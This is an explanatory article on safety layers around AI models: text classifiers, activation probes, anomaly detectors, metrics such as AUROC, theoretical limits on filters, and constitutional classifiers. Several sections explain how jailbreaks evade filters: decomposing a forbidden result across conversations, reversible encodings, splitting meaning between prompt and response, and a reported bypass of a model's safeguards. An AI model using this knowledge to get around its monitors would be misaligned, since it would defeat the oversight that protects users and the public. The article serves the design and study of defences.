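# Content-based and signal-based safety mechanisms in AI systems

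## What a safety layer observes and what makes it act

Companies that offer AI chatbots or agents usually add safety layers around the model. These are components outside the model's training that monitor exchanges (a user's prompt and the model's response) and can block, reroute or report them. Much of the published detail about these layers concerns cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, where a capable model could give serious help to a malicious user.

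Developers build these layers in two broad ways. A content-based layer acts when an exchange resembles a described or labelled category of harm, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A signal-based layer acts on a measured quantity rather than on a reading of the text, such as the model's internal activations, how improbable a prompt is, or the number of requests from one account. The two overlap a good deal in deployed systems, which is easiest to see by following a single exchange from end to end.

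### The path of one exchange

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot why pesticide poisoning makes the pupils shrink. The text of the question is the earliest information available to a safety layer, and an input classifier can evaluate it before the main model produces anything. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, bills a blocked request differently depending on whether the block came before or after the response began.

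The service then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model processes them in a series of stages. Engineers also call these stages layers, but they are unrelated to safety layers. At each stage the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 stages, so a prompt of 50 tokens produces 1,600 vectors. The model has to compute these vectors before it can produce the first word of its answer, so a safety layer can read them with little extra computation. It usually does this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probe, which takes one vector per token from a single stage near the middle of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues,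 2026) describes Anthropic's, which joins the vectors from all stages.

The model uses its activations to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The service samples one, appends it and repeats the cycle. A safety layer can also measure those probabilities and read the response as it grows. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues judges the response together with the prompt that produced it. It first assesses the prompt alone, then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model generates them. The timing of such checks matters because a service cannot take back words that have reached the user's screen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one approach, used in the two larger models of that family. Classifiers monitor the activations during generation, and if the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream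 while a separate check examines the content. The check either blocks the rest or lets the stream resume.

A safety layer can also monitor an account's activity over time. Forty questions over a week, each a step closer to a usable poison, are stronger evidence of harmful intent than a single question about how pesticides affect the pupils of the eye. At OpenAI, accounts that reach defined risk thresholds may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to human reviewers, and the consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each end user, so that enforcement applies to one person rather than to everyone who uses the product.

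A safety layer can raise an alarm without refusing anything. When a classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the request goes to a fallback model, Opus 5, which has weaker biological skills, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal workloads, activation classifiers run at every sampled token and only pass anything they flag to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

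These mechanisms are separate from the model's own refusals, which developers train into the model and which are part of its response. Kramár and colleagues justify monitoring by arguing that current training techniques do not make such refusals robust enough. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) expresses the separation as a formula in which the model produces an output *y* and the user receives *y′ = G(y)*, where *G* is the guardrail. A tester can therefore study *G* without changing the model, but the formula only fits layers that act on finished output, not those that read the prompt or the model's activations.

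Companies' own practice shows the separation more plainly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model to do what its safeguards forbid) on the model without its production safeguards, and treats the result as a measure of one layer among several. On one deliberately hard set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Layers outside the model would have to catch the 8.5% that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse. These layers help most if they fail on different prompts than the model does, so OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers.

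In one case, the output of a monitoring layer changes the model's trained behaviour. OpenAI makes Astra itself refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI's systems assess as higher risk.

### Two questions instead of one

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, sorts safety filters by the kind of software they are: language models that act as safeguards, programmable guardrails, and guardrails built from other kinds of machine learning. This helps readers choose a package but does little to show what the package will miss. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, list rule-based filters, supervised classifiers, anomaly detectors, detectors that inspect responses, and "internal-signal methods". These categories can overlap because some describe the evidence a detector uses and others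 describe what makes it flag something. For example, an anomaly detector, which learns what normal input looks like and flags departures from it, can run on internal signals.

It seems better to separate what a safety layer observes from what triggers it. The layer can observe text, activations, or statistics of text and traffic. Either similarity to examples labelled harmful or deviation from normal patterns can trigger it.

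| What the layer observes | Alarm: resemblance to labelled harm | Alarm: departure from the normal |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Moderation classifier trained on examples of forbidden exchanges | Anomaly detector trained on ordinary prompts only |
| Activations | Probe trained on harmful and harmless exchanges | Distance measure: how far the activations lie from those of ordinary prompts |
| Statistics of text or traffic | Rule that compares an account's request counts with those of known abusers | Perplexity filter: how improbable the text is under a language model |

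This arrangement is not standard, and the literature uses the word "signal" inconsistently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends monitoring "internal model signals", which are linear probes and activation classifiers trained to detect unsafe output and so belong in the left-hand column. OpenAI assesses accounts from "a variety of signals", and the Astra system card refers to "safety signals across conversations", which are used to recognise risks of self-harm or violence that no single message reveals. A reader can therefore tell almost nothing about which column a product belongs in from the phrase "signal-based" in its description.

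The probe is the clearest example of why the column matters. It reads a measured quantity, so it is signal-based. But Cunningham and colleagues trained it on the same data as their text classifiers, and took the training labels from one of those classifiers. The data were examples generated from a constitution (written rules in ordinary language) about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe therefore learned to reproduce a text classifier's decisions from activations, and what it detects is a content category. If a new kind of harm appears that the constitution does not cover, neither the classifier nor the probe will have been trained on an example of it. Either might still catch it if it resembles something in the training data, but reading activations is no reason to expect the probe to do better. OpenAI goes further in the same direction. Some of its activation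 classifiers only decide whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity, before a slower reasoning model judges the response.

Reading activations can also help catch attacks that text classifiers miss. When Cunningham and colleagues scored a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe and a text classifier ranked them less similarly than two text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of text classifiers did. Roughly, then, what a layer observes affects which disguises get past it, while what makes it act affects which harms it could ever catch. *AI Security Leaderboard* similarly argues that activation monitors can in many cases be harder to bypass than text filters, because they are tied to the computation that produces the answer.

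### The basic measures

Whatever a layer observes, it generally produces a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. In a hypothetical example, a layer has processed 1,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful exchanges that the layer flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Many papers call it recall or report its complement, the false-negative rate (10%). OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 monitors had a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult test set.

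A high detection rate is easy to achieve if false positives don't matter. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a mathematical treatment of output filters, calls a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by blocking nothing. Real services sometimes come close to blocking everything on a topic. Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier in August 2026 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

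The false-alarm rate, which papers usually call the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless exchanges that the layer flags. In the table it is 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 90 of 135, or 67%. A layer that flagged all 1,000 exchanges would have a detection rate of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 100% and a precision of 10%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, and falls steeply when harm is rarer than the one in ten assumed here.

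Publications often confuse these with the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the layer flags (13.5% in the table). Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic for a month without letting it act, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents the same number as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are nearly equal when almost all traffic is harmless, so the confusion matters little in that case, but they can differ widely on a test set with many attacks.

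Coverage is the range of harms, including unforeseen ones, that a layer can catch, and nobody can compute it from a table like this one. If all 100 harmful exchanges concern chemical weapons, a bank cannot infer from a 90% detection rate how well the layer detects fraud.

The last measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful exchange scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 exchanges make 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless exchange. In 76,950 of these pairs (90 × 855), the harmful exchange is above the threshold and the harmless one is below it, which is the right order. In 450 pairs (10 × 45), the order is wrong. In the other 12,600, both exchanges fall on the same side of the threshold and could be in either order, so the table only narrows the AUROC to between 0.855 and 0.995. Likewise, the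 AUROC alone does not determine the detection rate at the threshold a service uses.

AUROC also depends heavily on which harmless exchanges the tester picks. Nikolenko and colleagues used intermediate activations to compute how uncertain the model was about the next token at each position in a prompt. They then scored each prompt by the fraction of steps at which that uncertainty moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. They didn't train a classifier, but they had to learn the direction from data (down for Llama and Qwen, up for Gemma), so the method still relied on some knowledge of harm. On Llama, the mean AUROC was 0.941 against two ordinary sets of harmless prompts. Against harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, it was 0.348, which is worse than chance and means that the harmless prompts tended to score higher than the harmful ones.

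The measurement tracked how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful, as Nikolenko and colleagues conclude. They add that typical traffic consists of routine requests, for which the collapse does not necessarily mean more false alarms. That may hold for a general chatbot, but it is less applicable to cybersecurity, where, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts look very much like the common and valuable requests of people defending their own systems.

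## Whether the layer has to recognise harm

Because attackers and defenders can send such similar requests, the builder of a safety layer has to decide, before choosing a model or a threshold, whether the layer should raise an alarm when activity resembles described harm or when it departs from normal use. People in computer security have argued over this choice since the 1980s, and much of that argument applies to AI services.

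### The case for a description of harm

People decide what is harmful, through laws, company policies and reviewers' judgments, and the statistics of a text can't determine it on their own. A prompt in Old Norse, a full crash log and a chemist's private shorthand are all very improbable texts, but harmless. A request for a convincing fake message from a bank may be short, fluent and ordinary. An anomaly detector that measures only how improbable a text is would tend to flag the three harmless prompts and pass the request for the fake message. To do better, it needs a link between what it measures and the harm it should prevent, and people who have looked at harmful cases have to provide that link.

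Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, expresses what the right decision depends on as a relation:

*H = h(T, I, C)*

*H* is the correct label under a policy, harmful or harmless. *T* is the text of the request, *I* is the intent behind it, and *C* is the context of use, which includes the user's authorisation and role and the target of the action. Schwarz treats the relation as conceptual and does not estimate *h*. The notation doesn't specify how *T*, *I* and *C* combine, but it is still useful because it shows the information a layer would need to label every request correctly.

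Suppose 100 people send the same question about a malicious program. Ninety-five are investigating an attack on systems they are authorised to defend, and five plan to release a modified copy. A layer that reads only the text gives all 100 requests the same score, so it can only block everyone or nobody, and its AUROC on these requests is 0.5. Neither more training data nor a larger classifier would help, because the two groups differ only in *I* and *C*.

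Real requests are rarely identical, and the wording often contains evidence of the user's purpose. How much of *I* and *C* a layer can recover depends on what it observes:

- A text classifier has access to *T*, including whatever users claim about themselves. Someone who writes that they are a hospital toxicologist has added a sentence to *T*, and the layer cannot check it.
- An exchange classifier also reads the response. It can therefore judge how much help the user is about to get, though not who the user is.
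- A probe reads the model's representation of the request. That representation may include an inference about the user's purpose, but the model drew the inference from the same words. As Schwarz points out, the probe has no independently verified intent or authorisation, and in Schwarz's tests probes that did almost perfectly on broad collections of prompts blocked most legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones.
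- An anomaly detector compares the text or the activations with normal traffic, which brings it no closer to *I* or *C*.
- A layer that monitors an account over time gets better evidence of *I*.

Most of *C* lies outside the conversation, in a verified identity, a job or a list of systems that a tester has permission to attack. A layer can use this information only if the service collects it. This limits content-based and signal-based layers alike, so the relation only partly supports the content-based side. It shows that the text of a request is not enough to determine harm, but also that a measurement with no connection to *H* is even less useful for determining it.

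### The case against relying on a list

A list of harms can include only those its writer has thought of. Some harms are also hard to recognise in a finished text, even for a reader looking for them. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. No single sentence of such a plan has to resemble a forbidden category. The researchers expect the problem to become more pressing as AI systems grow more powerful and the consequences of their output become harder to foresee.

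Even a complete list leaves another weakness. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a user can assemble a forbidden result from permitted pieces requested in separate conversations. Any complex text consists of parts and a structure that joins them, and the user can break down the parts until each is harmless, in the extreme case into single letters. A filter that judges each response alone has no access to the structure, and blocking every possible part would block everything.

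Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme case is not much of a threat, because someone who can spell out a forbidden text letter by letter already has the text. For the attack to work, the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together, and still learn something from the answers. The danger therefore comes from pieces that are large enough to teach the user something but small enough to look innocent. The number of such pieces probably varies a lot between subjects, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend assessing the risk case by case. They note that the risk is greater when the model's output goes to a software tool, because the tool may combine the pieces itself, so the user's ignorance of how they fit together no longer protects against misuse.

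This objection supports signal-based layers less than one might expect. The pieces are ordinary as well as permitted, so an anomaly detector that examines one exchange at a time has no more basis for flagging them than a classifier does. Their accumulation may be unusual, but only a layer that connects requests to each other can measure it.

### The same dispute in intrusion detection

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) rests on the hypothesis that someone who exploits a computer system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally. A monitor could keep statistical profiles of normal behaviour, such as when a user logs in or how often a password fails, and report departures from them. The model was attractive because it could detect a wide range of intrusions without advance knowledge of the weakness or the type of attack.

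By the mid-1990s researchers had names for the two approaches. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes misuse detection, which searches for known patterns of intrusion, from anomaly detection, which assumes that an intrusion of unknown nature will produce behaviour not normally seen in the system. The paper presents an anomaly detector modelled loosely on the immune system, which can recognise foreign material it has never encountered.

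The detector monitors programs instead of people. A running program uses system calls to get services from the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. The detector first scans records of normal runs and stores which calls follow which within a short window. It then slides the same window along a new record and counts the pairs that are missing from its database. In a worked example, where the detector compares each call with the next three, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%. The database of normal behaviour was surprisingly small. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages generated more than 1.5 million system calls, but the database for windows of six calls needed only about 1,500 entries.

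Forrest and colleagues then ran four known attacks, three involving sendmail and one a printing program. With windows of 11 calls, between 0.3% and 5.3% of the comparisons were mismatches, although the detector had no description of any of the attacks. This is the best short argument for anomaly detection, but the experiment gave weaker evidence about false alarms. Normal test messages produced no mismatches, largely because Forrest and colleagues had added any mismatch from a normal message to the database while building it. They did not set an alarm threshold, and they left testing on a regularly used mail server for later. An innocent configuration error, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, produced 2.3% mismatches, more than two of the four attacks did.

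They also named attacks that they expected to miss. If an attacker exploits a program while it makes only its normal calls, the detector has nothing to count. It would also be unlikely to catch an intruder who uses another person's account. In Schwarz's notation, that intruder is a problem of *C*, because the actions may be normal for the account and only the authorisation is missing.

Responding to alarms was a separate problem. According to Somayaji and Forrest (2000), commercial intrusion detectors could already cut connections and stop programs, but administrators could not deploy these responses widely because the risk of, say, disconnecting a legitimate user's computer was too high. Somebody therefore had to analyse and respond to almost every anomaly, which made the detectors a burden.

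Ten years later Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asked why so few organisations used anomaly detectors based on machine learning when researchers had published so many. Their main explanation was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding meaningful things it has not seen. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from ordinary traffic, which varies so much that a sample rarely covers all of it. False alarms were another obstacle, because each one took an analyst's time. An alarm also showed only that something was different, so the analyst still had to work out whether the difference mattered. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to define the threat precisely and keep the task narrow, rather than give up on the approach.

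That advice fits the sendmail result well. A program's code is fixed, so its normal behaviour has a small and stable range. A general chatbot is much more like the network traffic on which earlier detectors failed, because people use it for homework, poetry and debugging in dozens of languages. An assistant that only answers questions about a bank's accounts is closer to sendmail, so an anomaly detector looks like a far more reasonable choice for it.

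AI services have one advantage over the administrators of 2000, because they can respond mildly to an alarm. Sending a request to a fallback model or a slower check disrupts a legitimate user much less than cutting off a network connection. But a person or another classifier still has to decide whether the flagged exchange is harmful, which requires a description of harm. An anomaly detector can postpone this judgment and make it necessary less often, but I doubt it can replace the judgment.

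### Two theoretical limits on filters

Two groups have tried to prove that filters must fail. Both results are correct under their assumptions, but a working service differs from those assumptions in ways that matter to its builders.

Glukhov and colleagues study filters that judge a text by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. No filter can therefore reliably decide, for every program a model reads or writes, whether it is malicious. They concede that the theorem does not technically apply to real computers, because it concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect malware as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

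Their second result covers outputs of limited length, and it needs three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that a user specifies to its own output.
- The user may be able to reverse a transformation that the filter does not know.
- A transformed version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the recipient can recover the original.

Under these assumptions, a filter that reads only the output must permit either everything or nothing to be consistent. For any text it permits, some reversible transformation would produce that text from a forbidden one, so the filter can never rule out that the text is a forbidden one in disguise.

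The theorem requires certainty, but a working layer acts on probabilities. A recipe for lentil soup could be an encoded recipe for something else, but it almost never is. The theorem gives no minimum error rate on real traffic and no estimate of the attacker's effort. The assumption about the model's abilities was doubtful in 2023, when models often made mistakes in such tasks. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools that run code to remove this obstacle, so it would be unwise to rely on those mistakes now. More important for the choice of layer, they did not consider methods that use a model's internal representations, and they state that the strict result does not apply to methods that examine prompt and output together. It therefore does not apply to an exchange classifier, although undecidable programs and assembled harm remain problems.

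They also observe that attackers usually don't know which outputs a filter permits, and so must use a general-purpose transformation. The result will often look unlike ordinary prose, and a statistical detector could measure that difference even when a content classifier recognises nothing. They themselves recommend treating the matter as a security problem and adding access controls and user monitoring. In Schwarz's terms, these measures supply some of the missing *I* and *C*.

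Ball and colleagues study what a filter can do with less computation than the model it guards. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to set but take a fixed, long computation to solve. It also assumes that the filter has only black-box access to the model, meaning that the filter's builder can send the model prompts and study the answers but the filter cannot use the model's internals.

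A companion theorem about outputs states that for every model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful under some standard of harm, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that use more computation than the model.

These theorems are existence proofs and give no estimate of how often a real filter fails. Ball and colleagues construct the models for the proof, and in the theorem on outputs they also construct the standard of harm. They admit that the behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. The precedent is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it is not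 evidence that any commercial model has the property.

The theorem on prompts covers every sufficiently fast test of the prompt, whether the test uses content or signals, so a perplexity filter or an anomaly detector fails on the constructed prompts just as a text classifier does. The theorem is a reason to want access to the model's internals. It does not cover probes, because they read the results of the model's own computation, although that alone does not prove that a probe would succeed. A developer can use a probe on its own model, but a company that rents a model and sees only prompts and answers usually cannot, so its position is much closer to the one in the theorem.

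Ball and colleagues defend their assumption that the filter is weaker than the model by arguing that an equally powerful filter could replace the model. This argument seems to overlook that a service can run a large, slow checker on the small share of traffic that a fast layer has flagged, without wanting that checker to answer users. The theorem would still apply to the fast layer, however, and the slow checker would never receive what the fast layer lets through.

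### Matching the threat to the layer

No kind of layer covers every threat, so the choice depends on which threat the builder has in mind. The entries below follow from what each layer observes. They show where detection is possible, not how often it succeeds.

| Threat | Layer that could detect it | What the builder needs | What can still get past it or go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known harm in plain words | Content-based: a text classifier on the prompt or the exchange | A written description of the harm, or labelled examples | Legitimate users with the same wording; separating them requires evidence of intent and context |
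| Known harm, disguised | An exchange classifier if the response is readable; a probe trained on the known harm; a statistical filter if the disguise makes the text improbable | Labelled examples for the classifier and probe, access to activations for the probe, ordinary text for the filter | Disguises that read like ordinary text and that the probe's training did not prepare it for |
| A new form of attack | Signal-based: an anomaly detector on text, activations or traffic | A representative sample of normal use, preferably from a narrow service | Attacks that look normal; harmless novelty also raises alarms, so a further check has to judge harm |
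| Harm spread over harmless requests | A monitor that connects requests across conversations and accounts | A history of requests, a way to link them, and a description of what the pieces could form | Pieces that the service cannot link to each other |

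## Building a classifier from a written policy

A builder who can describe a harm in advance still has to turn the description into something a computer can apply to millions of exchanges. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of this step in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a policy on chemical weapons, had a language model generate training examples from it, and fine-tuned two classifiers on those examples to guard a larger Claude model. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrow task.) Cunningham and colleagues developed their exchange classifier from this system.

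### Writing the policy

The policy is a constitution with a harmful section and a harmless section. The harmful section covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and about getting round the controls on their sale. The harmless section is much longer and lists everyday chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and common medicines, and many subjects with no chemistry in them. It also lists crimes such as counterfeiting money and planning an assassination, because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons.

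Some harmless entries, such as the purification of natural gas or the scaling up of agricultural production, repeat words from the harmful half. They are presumably there to stop the classifier from treating "purification" as suspicious in itself.

Adding the examples generated from the harmless half improved robustness against attacks by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained a fixed pool of harmless text. Harmless examples can help a classifier catch attacks because they allow the builder to set a lower threshold. Suppose a question about swimming-pool chlorine scores 0.7. The builder has to set the threshold above 0.7 to let it through, so a harmful exchange that scores 0.65 also gets through. If better training brings the chlorine question down to 0.2, the builder can lower the threshold below 0.65 and catch the harmful exchange.

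OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* is about a classifier that reads its policy directly, but most of its drafting advice also applies to a constitution. OpenAI recommends defining key terms, separating what violates the policy from what doesn't, and giving short examples from both sides of the boundary. It also advises writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", decide which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person.

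### Generating and varying the examples

Sharma and colleagues gave the constitution to a helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse requests. The model generated requests across all the categories, then both harmful and harmless responses to each one. Another model removed accidental refusals, because any left in the data under a "harmful" label would have trained the classifier to flag refusals as harmful.

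The researchers then varied the examples without changing their meaning, so that the labels still applied. They translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the surrounding instructions, and added known styles of jailbreak, alone and in combination. Classifiers generally became more robust as the number of transformations grew.

The researchers also trained an early prototype on attacks that a language model had generated. They left this data out of the later system because its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the harmful categories that they blurred the boundary. The researchers advise builders to check that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

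### Training it to judge an unfinished response

One of the two classifiers read the prompt and the other read the response. Both worked best when fine-tuned from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Assistant training teaches a model to treat certain content as harmful, and this may not match the policy. For example, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful has to unlearn this before it can apply a policy that covers only chemical weapons.

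The response classifier has a further difficulty, because each training label applies to a whole response but the classifier has to act while the response is still growing. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it to predict the final label after every token. Let *y* be 1 if the full response is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *pₜ* be the predicted probability of harm after *t* tokens. Training minimises

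*λ · N + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)*

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty that is close to zero when *pₜ* is close to *y* and grows steeply as the two move apart. *N* is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next word badly. Including it limits overfitting, and *λ* sets its weight.

At each token the classifier produces a score *sₜ* between 0 and 1. Using that score directly as *pₜ* makes training stable but doesn't match how the service works. If the scores of three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the service stops at the second token and the low third score can't undo it. The running maximum (0.1, 0.7, 0.7) describes this better, but then only the highest-scoring token affects the training, which can make it unstable. The researchers blended the two:

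*pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)*

The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

To test whether the classifier stopped responses early enough, researchers collected 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts. When the response classifier blocked one, they cut it off at the token where the classifier fired. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the part that a user would already have seen was harmful. Errors in the software around a classifier can also let flagged text through. During human testing, an implementation error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response, and for a while this looked like a universal jailbreak.

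### What the classifiers achieved and cost

The automated test used jailbreak attempts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, including 5,681 attempts built with disguises absent from the training data. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only its own refusal training, 86% of such attempts succeeded. With the classifiers, 4.4% succeeded, according to Anthropic.

In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That estimate depends heavily on the traffic and would be different for a service with short questions and long answers. The average prompt in the sample had about 19,300 tokens and the average response about 600, so roughly 97% of what the classifiers read was prompt.

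The paper's best-known result comes from a different system than these results do. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype had a different constitution and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version with the prototype's constitution lowered the false-alarm rate to about 1.74% and resisted a sample of the recorded attacks better than the prototype had, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to it. The paper therefore doesn't show both low refusals and resistance to determined attackers in any single system.

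### Reading the prompt and response together

A classifier that reads only responses cannot distinguish whether "Yes, but double the amount and leave it overnight" is advice about bread dough or about a poison, and one that reads only prompts runs before there is a response to check. If neither the prompt nor the response looks harmful on its own, the exchange gets past both classifiers, however accurate each is at its own task.

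Sharma and colleagues knew of this gap and tried to close it by training the prompt classifier to block any attempt to set up a code or otherwise make the response unreadable without the prompt. Their instructions to the classifier also covered teaching the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. That rule would block even people who write puzzles or invent languages for fun.

Cunningham and colleagues still found ways to split the meaning between prompt and response, so they replaced the separate prompt and response classifiers with a single exchange classifier. This took surprisingly little work, because they could let their existing prompt classifier keep reading as the response grew, with no special training for the new role. Testers then found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per query, although they found few in either system. Safeguard costs rose by about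 50% because the exchange classifier was larger than the old response classifier.

### Three places to keep the policy

Builders can also either build the policy into the classifier or supply it with each item. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is an early ready-made safety classifier. OpenAI's guide groups it with models that have built-in definitions of "unsafe" and a fixed list of categories. Such models suit a company whose rules match the list, but a forum that wants to remove advice on cheating in a particular video game would probably find no category for it.

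OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a reasoning model used as a classifier. The model receives a policy and a piece of content, works out how the policy applies, and returns a decision with its reasoning. The developer can rewrite the policy and apply the new version to the next message. OpenAI trained its internal version of the model by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts on policy-labelling tasks.

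| Form of policy | Example | What a change of policy requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of categories | Llama Guard | Retraining, or a different classifier | The list may not match the service's rules |
| Constitution | Constitutional Classifiers | New examples and another round of fine-tuning | The classifier sees only examples, so they have to convey the policy |
| Policy read at run time | gpt-oss-safeguard | Editing the text | Slower and more expensive for each item |

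The flexibility reduces accuracy as well as requiring more computing. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which received 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers used a smaller model, yet stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. Those were 2024 models, and the gap may have narrowed since.

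Such a model also works best with a short policy. The guide recommends 400 to 600 tokens, perhaps a page of text, although the model can produce reasonable results with 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. A service that covers 15 kinds of harm may therefore need several separate checks per message, which multiplies the computing power required. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total computing power for safety reasoning.

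A run-time policy makes most sense when a harm is new, the rules are still changing, or few examples exist. Once the rules have settled and reviewers have collected enough examples, a dedicated classifier is the better choice for a service with heavy traffic. OpenAI has also started to supply policies, and its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces a set written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

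### Drawing the line in cybersecurity

It is fairly easy to write a policy on chemical weapons, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make them. Cybersecurity is harder, because defenders also look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and sometimes write exploits (programs that use those flaws). In July 2026 Anthropic published the four tiers that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should distinguish.

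| Tier | What places an activity there | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Professionals do it daily, but it is dangerous without authorisation | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find | Block until access controls improve |
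| Low-risk dual use | Use leans towards defence | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Anthropic explains that who does the work, and with what authorisation, separates a legitimate penetration test from a break-in. In Schwarz's notation this is *C*, which the classifiers can't observe. So Anthropic blocks both, which hinders legitimate testers.

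Vulnerability finding is the awkward case because it appears in two tiers, and its tier depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. This is a sensible way to judge risk, since an attacker gains little from help that is available elsewhere, but it is a poor rule for labelling training examples. Nothing in an exchange reliably shows what other models can do, and the right label may change whenever a competitor releases a better one. The line between the tiers had already mattered outside Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* recounts that a government export control directive in June 2026 followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify vulnerabilities.

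Because evidence of authorisation is missing, the rule for later models depends on the form of the code, which is easier to see. Anthropic first applied this rule to Claude Opus 5, allowing it to look for vulnerabilities in source code (the text programmers write) but not in compiled programs (machine instructions). It kept the rule for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic argues that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, and that searching compiled programs is more commonly an offensive technique.

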